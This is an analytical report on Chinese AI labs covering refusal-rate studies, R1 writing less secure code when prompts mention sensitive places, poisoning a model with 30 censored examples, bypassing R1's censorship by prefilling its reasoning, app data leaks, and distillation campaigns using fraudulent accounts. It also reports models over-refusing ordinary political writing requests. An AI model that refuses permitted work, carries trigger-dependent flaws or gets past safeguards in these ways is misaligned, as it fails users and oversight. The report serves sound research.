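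GLM-5's results show why an English-only test can be misleading. But CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and did not have a blind human panel check the scores. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The results therefore reflect what OpenRouter's users saw, and the effects of the models' weights cannot be separated from those of any changes the hosts made.

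Liu and colleagues tested newer models, including Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max, a DeepSeek model and ByteDance's Doubao. In English, these four refused 86 per cent of requests about political activity in China, compared with 24 per cent for activity in foreign countries and 28.5 per cent in invented places. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

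On average across all the places, the four models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government and 42 per cent of requests to express an opinion against it. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which targets collective action more than criticism.

In Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often deflected requests without openly refusing. Deflections made up 23 per cent of the Chinese answers and 2 per cent of the English ones. Counting them as failures to help widened the gap again, but it remained smaller than in English.

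There appear to be no comparable results for the two best-known models of 2026, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. CAISI tested V4 in five areas, including cyber skills and mathematics, but did not test it for censorship. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrated on cyber skills. Results for R1 or K2.5 are a poor guide to these models, because labs can easily change a model's refusals between versions.

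### Sensitive words and insecure code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that political content could also affect R1's programming. Its researchers gave R1 coding tasks with irrelevant but politically sensitive details added, such as a statement that the program was for use in Tibet, and compared how often the code had security flaws. According to CEIAS, R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time, and the sensitive details raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50 per cent.

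That is a relative increase. If it applies to the 19 per cent baseline, the rate would rise to about 28 per cent, not 69 per cent. "Up to" also means the figure is the largest effect among the phrases CrowdStrike tried. When researchers try many phrases, the largest effect is likely to be partly luck, so another team should retest that phrase on new tasks.

The comparison is good evidence that the added words affect the code, if the tasks were otherwise identical and the researchers repeated them often enough. But it does not show that DeepSeek wanted Tibetans to have insecure software. To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence such as training examples that pair Tibet with faulty code, or instructions from managers.

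An accident of training is at least as plausible an explanation. Naseh and colleagues added small numbers of censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 examples and trained a small Qwen model on it. With 30 added, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other political subjects and sometimes skipped its reasoning on science questions, though nobody had trained it to do either. If a sensitive word makes R1 reason less before it writes code, the code could get worse without anyone planning it.

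Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether R1 reasons less on the affected tasks and whether making it reason removes the effect. They could also add details about other poor or remote regions, in case R1 associates such places with low-quality software. A higher rate of flaws is a problem for a company that uses the code, whatever the cause.

### Retraining the censorship away

Because R1's weights are public, other companies can retrain the model. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this in early 2025 and called the result R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. The company identified about 300 censored topics and trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

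The retrained model, R1 1776, censored none of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues gave it. They also found a way around the original R1's censorship without retraining, by starting the model's reasoning for it with an ordinary opening phrase. R1 then gave a full answer to 97.9 per cent of the prompts, so it had much of the information that it normally withheld.

R1 1776 did less well on accuracy. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of the prompts and had two OpenAI models choose the more factual answer between R1 1776's and that of the original R1, whose reasoning had been started for it. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answer 58 per cent of the time, and o3 did so 62.5 per cent of the time. In one case R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of the Charter 08 manifesto.

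With 600 comparisons, these preferences are unlikely to be due to luck. But the judges were AI models, which can make factual mistakes, and the researchers were comparing their own method with a rival product. The test also used only English prompts, so it does not show how R1 1776 performs in Chinese.

DeepSeek had released six smaller Qwen and Llama models distilled from R1, each of which censored at most 0.3 per cent of the same prompts. Another model evidently does not acquire R1's censorship unless its training examples contain enough of it. A company that builds on Chinese weights therefore has to test its own version, since results for the original may not apply to it.

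### Do American models do the same?

Defenders of the Chinese labs can object that American models also refuse political requests and give slanted answers. The best comparative evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on online speech. The board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in five countries that punish such criticism, including China, and five places that do not.

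| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more restrictive on this test than either DeepSeek model. It refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. The board ran the DeepSeek models on American companies' cloud services with the content filters off, so the results don't include any blocking by DeepSeek's own app. All the prompts were in English, so the test would also have missed any extra censorship in Chinese.

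The result is consistent with Pan and Xu's, because they mostly asked for facts, while the board asked for material that attacks someone. American models almost always answered the factual questions, but some refused to write the flyers, at times because criticism could put people at risk or break local law. A Chinese model is therefore much more likely to censor a question about what happened in 1989, but models from either country may refuse to write a flyer.

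Liu and colleagues found that both American and Chinese models refused requests about political activity in China more often than requests about foreign democracies, but the gap was much larger for the Chinese models. The American models refused 23 per cent of requests about China and none about foreign democracies, compared with 86 and 24 per cent for the Chinese models. But averages for a whole country depend heavily on which models a tester picks. In a separate comparison of harmful requests, the Chinese models' extra reluctance on political subjects was 18 percentage points, which was not statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

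Not all American models become more reluctant to comply when the subject is China. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of requests based on 50 factual claims critical of China and 70 per cent of requests based on harmless claims.

American models can also pick up Chinese propaganda from their training data. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a peer-reviewed study in *Nature* that compared models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88 per cent of the time for Claude Opus and 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o. These figures don't measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were.

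The researchers also trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. Propaganda in the training data can therefore slant a model without its developer choosing to, and it may explain some of the slant in Chinese models. It is less likely to explain why R1 skips its reasoning and gives a stock answer, because DeepSeek probably trained that behaviour into the model on purpose.

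## Examining the app and its servers for data exposure

Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app, rather than a downloaded copy of the model, sends their questions and data about their phone to the company's servers. Security researchers have recorded what the app transmits and searched the servers for data that anyone could reach over the internet. Regulators have also questioned the company.

### The open database

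In late January 2025, when DeepSeek had just become famous, the cloud-security company Wiz checked the lab's defences. According to Wiz's blog post, its researchers began with a routine survey of DeepSeek's public internet addresses. They found about 30, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot and a service status page. Within minutes they also found a database that required no password.

The database held more than a million lines of logs, the records a service writes automatically so that engineers can trace faults. The logs dated from 6 January and included users' chats in plain text, details of internal systems, and secret keys, which programs use in place of passwords. A visitor had full control of the database and could have changed its contents as well as read them.

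Wiz's researchers did not know whom to contact at DeepSeek, so they sent their findings to every company email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess, according to WIRED's *Exposed DeepSeek Database Revealed Chat Prompts and Internal Data*. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour.

Fortune (2025) and other outlets relied on Wiz's account, and no other team appears to have published its own examination of the database. The account is still strong evidence, because the database was at DeepSeek's own addresses, and the company closed it promptly after Wiz's warning and does not appear to have disputed the finding. DeepSeek had kept at least some chats in readable form and had failed to take one of the most basic security precautions.

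The resulting harm is much less clear. Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, told Reuters that the database had been so easy to find that others had probably found it too. That is a reasonable guess, but the best evidence would be DeepSeek's connection records, which the company has not published. The date of the oldest log line also does not show how long the database was open. CPO Magazine pointed out that earlier intruders might have taken keys that gave them further access to DeepSeek's systems. Closing the database would not have stopped them unless DeepSeek also replaced the keys.

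Some accounts exaggerated the finding. Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025) described a leak of data "belonging to over one million users", then gave the correct figure of over one million log lines. A single conversation can generate many lines, and some lines may not concern a user. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many people's chats were in the database.

### How far a finder may look

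Wiz followed the custom of responsible disclosure, in which the finder of a security flaw tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair and only then publishes. A common deadline for software flaws is 90 days. DeepSeek could fix its problem much faster by restricting access to the database, so Wiz could publish the same day it warned the company.

The law also limits what someone who finds exposed data may do. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear whether leaving a server without a password authorises strangers to access it. Since May 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith research, meaning work that aims to find or fix flaws and avoids harm. But this policy does not bind other countries' prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

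Wiz said it had listed what the database contained but had run no more intrusive queries. It therefore did not try the keys, count the affected users or test whether a visitor could also have taken passwords and files from the server, which it said might be possible depending on DeepSeek's settings. More intrusive queries might have revealed more, but they would have invaded users' privacy and perhaps broken the law.

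### What the app sends

To find out what an app transmits, a tester installs it on a phone and routes the phone's internet traffic through a computer that records it. Apps usually encrypt their messages, so the tester sets the phone to trust that computer, which can then decrypt them. The tester also takes apart the app's code to look for components and destinations that did not appear in the recording. The tester can look up which organisation holds each internet address in public registers.

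NowSecure (2025), a Chicago company that tests mobile apps, found that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data about the phone without encryption because DeepSeek had switched off an Apple protection that prevents this. Anyone with access to a network that carried the data could read or alter it. Elsewhere the app used an outdated form of encryption and contained the key needed to undo it. It also stored usernames and passwords insecurely, though a thief would typically need the unlocked phone to recover them.

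These are serious mistakes, but the published evidence does not show that the app exposed "prompt data", one of the risks listed in NowSecure's summary. The unencrypted messages NowSecure described contained information such as the phone's language and operating system, and the chat addresses it listed all used encrypted connections. On this evidence, an eavesdropper on a café's Wi-Fi could have learned about a customer's phone but could not have read the customer's conversation with DeepSeek.

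NowSecure also saw the app send device data to Volcengine (or Volcano Engine), a cloud platform owned by ByteDance. One Volcengine address was in the United States and belonged to an American telecoms company, so an address alone doesn't reliably show who controls the data. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was only using ByteDance's cloud services or sharing data with the company more broadly.

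SecurityScorecard's *A Deep Peek at DeepSeek* describes a similar test of the Android app. The security firm found weak encryption and ByteDance components that measure how the app performs. The app shut itself down when it detected the tester's tools, which the firm considered unusual for a company that claims to be transparent. But banking apps and games often do the same to deter fraud and cheating. SecurityScorecard found no overtly malicious behaviour and said DeepSeek's privacy policy covered the traffic it saw.

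SecurityScorecard also warned that the app sent data to "domains linked to Chinese state-owned entities". The technical part of its article lists servers with addresses registered to China Telecom and China Unicom, two state-owned network operators. Private companies in China commonly use their networks too, so the addresses are good evidence that data went to China, but not that a government agency received it.

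A tester also cannot follow the data once it reaches a server. In September 2026, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing unnamed sources, that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic had alleged that both labs were passing sensitive user data to its Claude models. Someone recording the traffic from either lab's app would have seen only an ordinary message to that lab, because any forwarding would have happened between servers. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reported that regulators had questioned staff at both labs but had not decided on a penalty. Neither lab had commented publicly.

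### South Korea's findings

A regulator can ask a company what happens on its servers. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) began inspecting DeepSeek in early 2025, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February. In April, the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts and data about their devices to Volcano Engine, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

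DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers. It told the PIPC that it used Volcano Engine's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience, and that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance's other operations. The PIPC replied that these purposes did not require the prompts, and confirmed that DeepSeek had stopped sending them on 10 April. DeepSeek's admission is better evidence of the transfers than any of the traffic studies, but it does not show that ByteDance used the prompts for its own purposes or passed them on.

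The commission estimated that the transfers could have affected about 1.5 million users. That number seems to come from multiplying 50,000 daily users by the 30 days the app was available. If so, the commission counted someone who used DeepSeek every day as 30 users, and the number of people affected was smaller.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports an official's comment that ChatGPT also sends data abroad. The official objected to DeepSeek doing so without telling its users. DeepSeek admitted to the commission that it had given too little thought to Korean data protection law, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*.

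DeepSeek accepted some of the commission's recommendations. It published a revised privacy policy in Korean and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The case now appears closed. The latest entry in Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* is from November 2025, when the PIPC presented the case in a competition for good public administration.

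### The Italian and German cases

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was no longer in the stores but that people in Italy could still use the website. It concluded that the GDPR did apply and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data.

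Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists several breaches. DeepSeek had not explained its legal grounds for using people's data, had no representative in the EU and stored data in China without the required safeguards. The order based the last finding on DeepSeek's own privacy policy. It allowed for further measures after a full investigation, but Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority requested DeepSeek to provide information* lists no later step. The ban does not appear to have been lifted.

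The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to make its data transfers lawful, end them or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June the commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Kamp said DeepSeek had not provided convincing evidence that it protected German users' data in China to the standard EU law requires.

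The notice obliged Apple and Google to review the complaint, but not to remove the app. Neither company appears to have announced a ban since. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis called Berlin's approach an overreach, partly because he considered the claim of an illegal transfer weak. European guidelines generally define a transfer as one organisation sending data to another, so a user who types a question directly into a Chinese company's app may not be making a transfer. Even if Christakis is right, DeepSeek could have broken other parts of the GDPR, such as those on security and on informing users.

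### Careless security, storage in China and state access

Wiz and NowSecure showed that DeepSeek was careless with security in early 2025. Such carelessness helps criminals and foreign spies as much as it helps the Chinese government, and it would be dangerous wherever the servers were. Yet people often cite all these findings as evidence that the Chinese government reads DeepSeek users' chats.

According to the privacy policy that SecurityScorecard reviewed, DeepSeek stores chats, uploaded files and "keystroke patterns or rhythms" on "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". No traffic study is needed to establish this, but researchers can use one to check whether the app sends anything the policy leaves out.

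State access is harder to investigate. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, and Kamp said that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to data held by Chinese companies. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies, partly for this reason. In its notice, quoted in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026), the department warned that use of the service "may result" in transfers of sensitive data, which "could produce actionable intelligence". The quoted passages concern what China could do and do not describe a case in which it obtained a user's chats.

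In June 2025, a senior US official made the stronger allegation to Reuters that DeepSeek shared user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official published no evidence. Responding to the Korean findings in April, China's Foreign Ministry had said that the government would never ask companies to collect or store data illegally, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. That denial does not rule out requests that Chinese law allows.

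There is no public proof that the Chinese state has read foreign users' DeepSeek chats. But a secret government request for chats would leave no trace in the app's traffic, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence that it has not happened. A leaked order or testimony from a former employee would be much more informative than another test of the app. A government department can reasonably ban the service because of the legal risk without waiting for such evidence.

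### Comparable exposures at American companies

American AI companies have also exposed data, though the cases differ in what was exposed and whether anyone is known to have obtained it.

| Case | Data involved | Did outsiders obtain the data? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's database, January 2025 | Chats, secret keys and system details | Wiz saw some; otherwise unknown |
| OpenAI's supplier Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details | Yes, an attacker exported them |
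| ChatGPT bug, March 2023 | Titles of other users' chats, and some subscribers' payment details | Yes, some users saw other people's data |
| Microsoft's AI researchers, 2023 | 38 terabytes of internal files, including passwords, keys and staff messages | Wiz found them; otherwise unknown |

Mixpanel measured how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. An attacker broke into Mixpanel's systems and exported data about OpenAI's customers. OpenAI disclosed the theft on 26 November 2025 and stopped using Mixpanel. OpenAI said the stolen data did not include chats, passwords, secret keys or payment details. Unlike in DeepSeek's case, the data were certainly stolen, but they were much less sensitive than the chats and keys in DeepSeek's database.

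The Microsoft case is closer to DeepSeek's. Wiz found that a link meant for sharing training data also gave access to backups of two employees' computers, which contained more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft disabled the link two days after Wiz reported it and said no customer data had been exposed. Microsoft's mistake was similarly basic, although it did not expose the public's chats.

These cases show that DeepSeek's lapse was not unique, but not whether Chinese labs are more careless than American ones. Wiz looked at DeepSeek because the company was in the news, and nobody knows how many similar databases went unnoticed elsewhere. In November 2025 Wiz reported that it had checked 50 leading private AI companies, most of them American, and found that 65 per cent had leaked passwords, keys or similar secrets on the code-sharing site GitHub. A fair comparison would check Chinese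 and American labs in the same way at the same time.

Regulators have also investigated non-Chinese services. Before examining DeepSeek, South Korea's commission spent about five months inspecting six AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to The Asia Business Daily. Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023 and let it return after OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. DeepSeek made similar changes in South Korea, but in Italy it denied that the law applied to it.

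## Judging whether a model was trained on a rival's outputs

American companies and officials have accused all five labs of distilling ChatGPT, Claude and other American models without permission. The accusations rest mostly on customer logs that only the accusers hold. Outsiders can read the published summaries of those logs and look for traces of distillation in the finished models.

### What an accuser has to show

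A complete case needs evidence that someone collected a large number of the rival model's answers, that a particular lab was responsible, that the lab trained a model on those answers, and that the training made the model noticeably better. Press reports often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of all four.

| Claim | Best evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody collected the answers | The provider's logs | Published totals and descriptions |
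| A particular lab was responsible | Account, payment and network records | Very little, unless the lab admits it |
| The lab trained on the answers | The lab's data, code or staff | Possible traces in the model |
| The answers improved the model | The same training with and without them | Similar experiments on other models |

Labs also question rivals' models to compare them with their own, so a large number of questions does not prove that a lab trained on the answers. Running a rival's model through 100 tests of 1,000 questions each would generate 100,000 exchanges.

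### OpenAI's charges against DeepSeek

In late January 2025, days after R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish that evidence. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in favour of sanctions, describes two related allegations. Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly seen people with suspected links to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

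These three pieces of evidence may not be independent. Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and business partner, its researchers described activity on OpenAI's service, and Sacks could have relied on either company.

OpenAI was more specific in a February 2026 memo to the US House select committee on China, alleging that DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways" and had used intermediaries to get around OpenAI's restrictions. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), OpenAI also told Congress that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. The memo's claims concern who collected the outputs and why, but outsiders can't use them to test whether DeepSeek's models improved as a result.

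### Anthropic's 16 million exchanges

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a question and its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a minimum number of exchanges for each lab, from which readers can work out each lab's share.

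| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about 21% |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% |

Anthropic listed DeepSeek first in its report even though DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges. *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of personal notes on the report, attributes this to DeepSeek's fame, but that is a guess. Headlines that named DeepSeek first and cited all 16 million exchanges gave a misleading impression of its part.

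Anthropic identified the labs by comparing technical and account records with what it knew about the companies and their staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in the results, but the labs had bought access through resellers, who mix the requests of many customers. If Anthropic made a mistake in separating those customers, it could attribute one lab's exchanges to another.

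The evidence of training is mostly circumstantial. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary business customer might also switch quickly to a better model, but Anthropic also describes huge numbers of near-identical requests aimed at a few valuable skills, which are harder to explain as ordinary use.

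### What that many answers could teach

Even the largest of these collections is far too small to give a frontier model its general knowledge. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 300 million tokens, or 0.002 per cent of the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train V3. MiniMax's 13 million would contain 26 billion, or less than 0.2 per cent of V3's total.

Post-training needs far fewer examples than pretraining. DeepSeek used about 800,000 to pass R1's reasoning ability to smaller Qwen and Llama models. MiniMax and Moonshot would therefore have had ample material to do the same. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be enough to teach a narrower skill or habit. In the censorship experiment by Naseh and colleagues, 30 examples about Taiwan were enough to change how a small model answered.

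DeepSeek's exchanges reportedly included attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, requests for safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, and grading tasks. In a grading task, the lab's model writes an answer and Claude scores it against a list of criteria. The training program then strengthens whatever led to high scores, so the lab's model learns from Claude's judgement without being trained on Claude's answers. R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million answers during its training, so 150,000 grades would have covered about 3 per cent of a run that size.

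Researchers disagree about how much imitation can achieve. *AI-assisted annotations* cites a 2023 paper by Gudibande and colleagues, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which found that models trained on a proprietary model's outputs picked up its style but little of its ability on unfamiliar tasks. That study predates reasoning models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model in two ways and tested it on a 2024 American mathematics competition. It scored 47 per cent after reinforcement learning alone and 73 per cent after training on examples from R1.

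This experiment is good evidence that a stronger model's written reasoning can help a smaller model a great deal. It doesn't show how much Claude's answers helped MiniMax's model, which was much larger and had other training. To measure that, MiniMax would have to retrain the model without those answers.

### Models that say they are ChatGPT or Claude

Outsiders can question a model without access to any company's logs. Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users posted conversations in which it called itself ChatGPT. One explanation is that DeepSeek trained it on ChatGPT's answers, some of which contained that name.

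A model that says it is ChatGPT may have picked this up from web pages, because people have been posting conversations with ChatGPT online since 2022. Web pages from 2024 contain the words "I am ChatGPT" many times, and a model trained on them may repeat those words simply because they are the most likely answer to a question about which chatbot it is. In December 2023, users found that Google's Gemini sometimes said it was Baidu's chatbot when asked in Chinese, but few people concluded that Google had secretly distilled Baidu's model.

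A model's claim to be ChatGPT is weak evidence that it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, unless models that were not trained on them make the claim much less often. The true rates are unknown. If 60 per cent of models trained on ChatGPT's answers sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT, and 40 per cent of other recent models did too, seeing one such claim would raise a 50 per cent probability of distillation only to 60 per cent. A correct name is no better as evidence that a model was not distilled, because a developer can teach a model its own name with a small number of examples.

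### Classifiers of writing style

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into groups. To build one for writing style, researchers give it texts from several known models, and it learns which words, sentence patterns and formatting are typical of each. They then give it texts from a suspected student model to see which known model's writing those texts resemble.

In March 2025 Copyleaks, a company that sells tools for detecting plagiarism and AI-written text, reported that its classifiers attributed about 74 per cent of R1's texts to OpenAI. Many people took this as evidence of copying. Copyleaks also tested Microsoft's Phi-4 and found that more than 99 per cent of its texts matched none of the known models, even though Microsoft had openly used OpenAI's models to write much of Phi-4's training data. Because the classifiers missed a model known to have learned from OpenAI's outputs,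 it is hard to know what a match means.

Web text is again an innocent explanation for a match. A model can pick up ChatGPT's style from the articles, homework answers and code comments that people have written with it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also points out that once one Chinese developer has extracted an American model's abilities, others can distill that developer's model. A lab's model could therefore write like Claude even if the lab never sent Claude a question.

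A fairer test would compare the suspected model with others trained on web pages from the same period, including some whose developers had certainly not distilled a rival's model. If the suspected model were the only one that wrote like ChatGPT, its web training data would be a poor explanation for the resemblance.

Better still, a provider could plant a rare, harmless pattern in its answers to suspicious accounts and later test the lab's open-weight model for it. The provider would need to record the pattern with a neutral party in advance, so that nobody could accuse it of choosing a coincidental match after the fact. Anyone could then repeat the test, since the model's weights are public. None of the accusers appears to have published such a result.

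### DeepSeek's answer in *Nature*

The best reply from an accused lab came in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper with the reviewers' questions and DeepSeek's answers. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model, V3, had been trained on web pages, including any AI-written text on them. DeepSeek said some of those pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models but that it had not included them on purpose.

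R1-Zero makes DeepSeek's denial about reasoning more believable because DeepSeek trained that model without example solutions. OpenAI also hid the full reasoning of o1, the obvious model to copy, from customers. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's answer as convincing as it could be in a publication. Reviewers do not inspect a lab's servers, and Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely certain. But he said other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested that it probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

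The denial is also narrower than the accusations. DeepSeek denied only that it trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning examples, which does not rule out its use of other outputs in other stages of training. The denial does not cover Anthropic's charges, which came five months later.

### The accusations of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House made the most prominent new charge, alleging that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale for Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). These innovations show that Moonshot did original work, but a lab can design a new kind of model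 and still train it on a rival's answers.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, initially said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning from 4,000 accounts.

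The 16,000 examples amount to only four requests per account, and about a thousandth of the exchanges Anthropic had attributed to MiniMax. Hidden reasoning is more useful for training than ordinary answers, but so few examples could not explain most of K3's ability. According to *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

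Anthropic published much larger numbers that month. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals for different periods, so daily averages make a fairer comparison. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns lasted all three months.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
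| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's two-week total is 80 times its total in the February report. However, some of the exchanges may not have been used for training. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. It says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training. The totals can also be too low, because a lab can buy transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, as SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly did. Those conversations would appear in Anthropic's logs under the original users.

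The September report has better evidence of training than the February one. SenseTime allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, and Alibaba allegedly used it to help build its own training systems. If so, Anthropic's logs could contain the labs' code and instructions as well as the answers they collected. Anthropic has not published those logs. It names Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 as one of the models that benefited, but CEIAS was already testing Qwen 3.5 in April, before the period when Anthropic counted the 151 million exchanges. Any exchanges Alibaba used for that version must therefore have taken place earlier.

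Anthropic's account also does not fit well with the White House's charge about K3. The company wrote that the campaigns it had attributed to Chinese labs since February targeted its Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved its stronger Fable or Mythos models. That case seems to be Z.ai's abandoned attempt to distill Fable. Anthropic names only Opus when describing Moonshot's activity. The evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it used Fable 5 to train K3.

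### The American agencies' advisory

Three US agencies did make the Fable claim in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses the five labs and a sixth, StepFun, of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models. The agencies called distillation the core of the labs' development strategy. They listed the American models and skills that each lab had allegedly targeted, but did not include the logs.

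Some entries in the agencies' lists cannot be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek had released both models by 20 January 2025, before Claude 3.7 (February), GPT-5 (August) and Sonnet 4.5 (September) came out. The agencies may have meant later revisions of R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they gave. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download and use, so training on its answers would normally be allowed.

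These errors suggest that someone combined material about different models and dates without checking it closely, but they do not disprove the main charge. The agencies may also have relied partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Caixin Global describes as champions of the investigation. If so, the advisory does not independently confirm the companies' claims.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That data probably cost little. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens for GPT-4o's output in late 2024, so 10 billion tokens would have cost $100,000. DeepSeek would have saved more on the research it avoided, but nobody has measured that saving.

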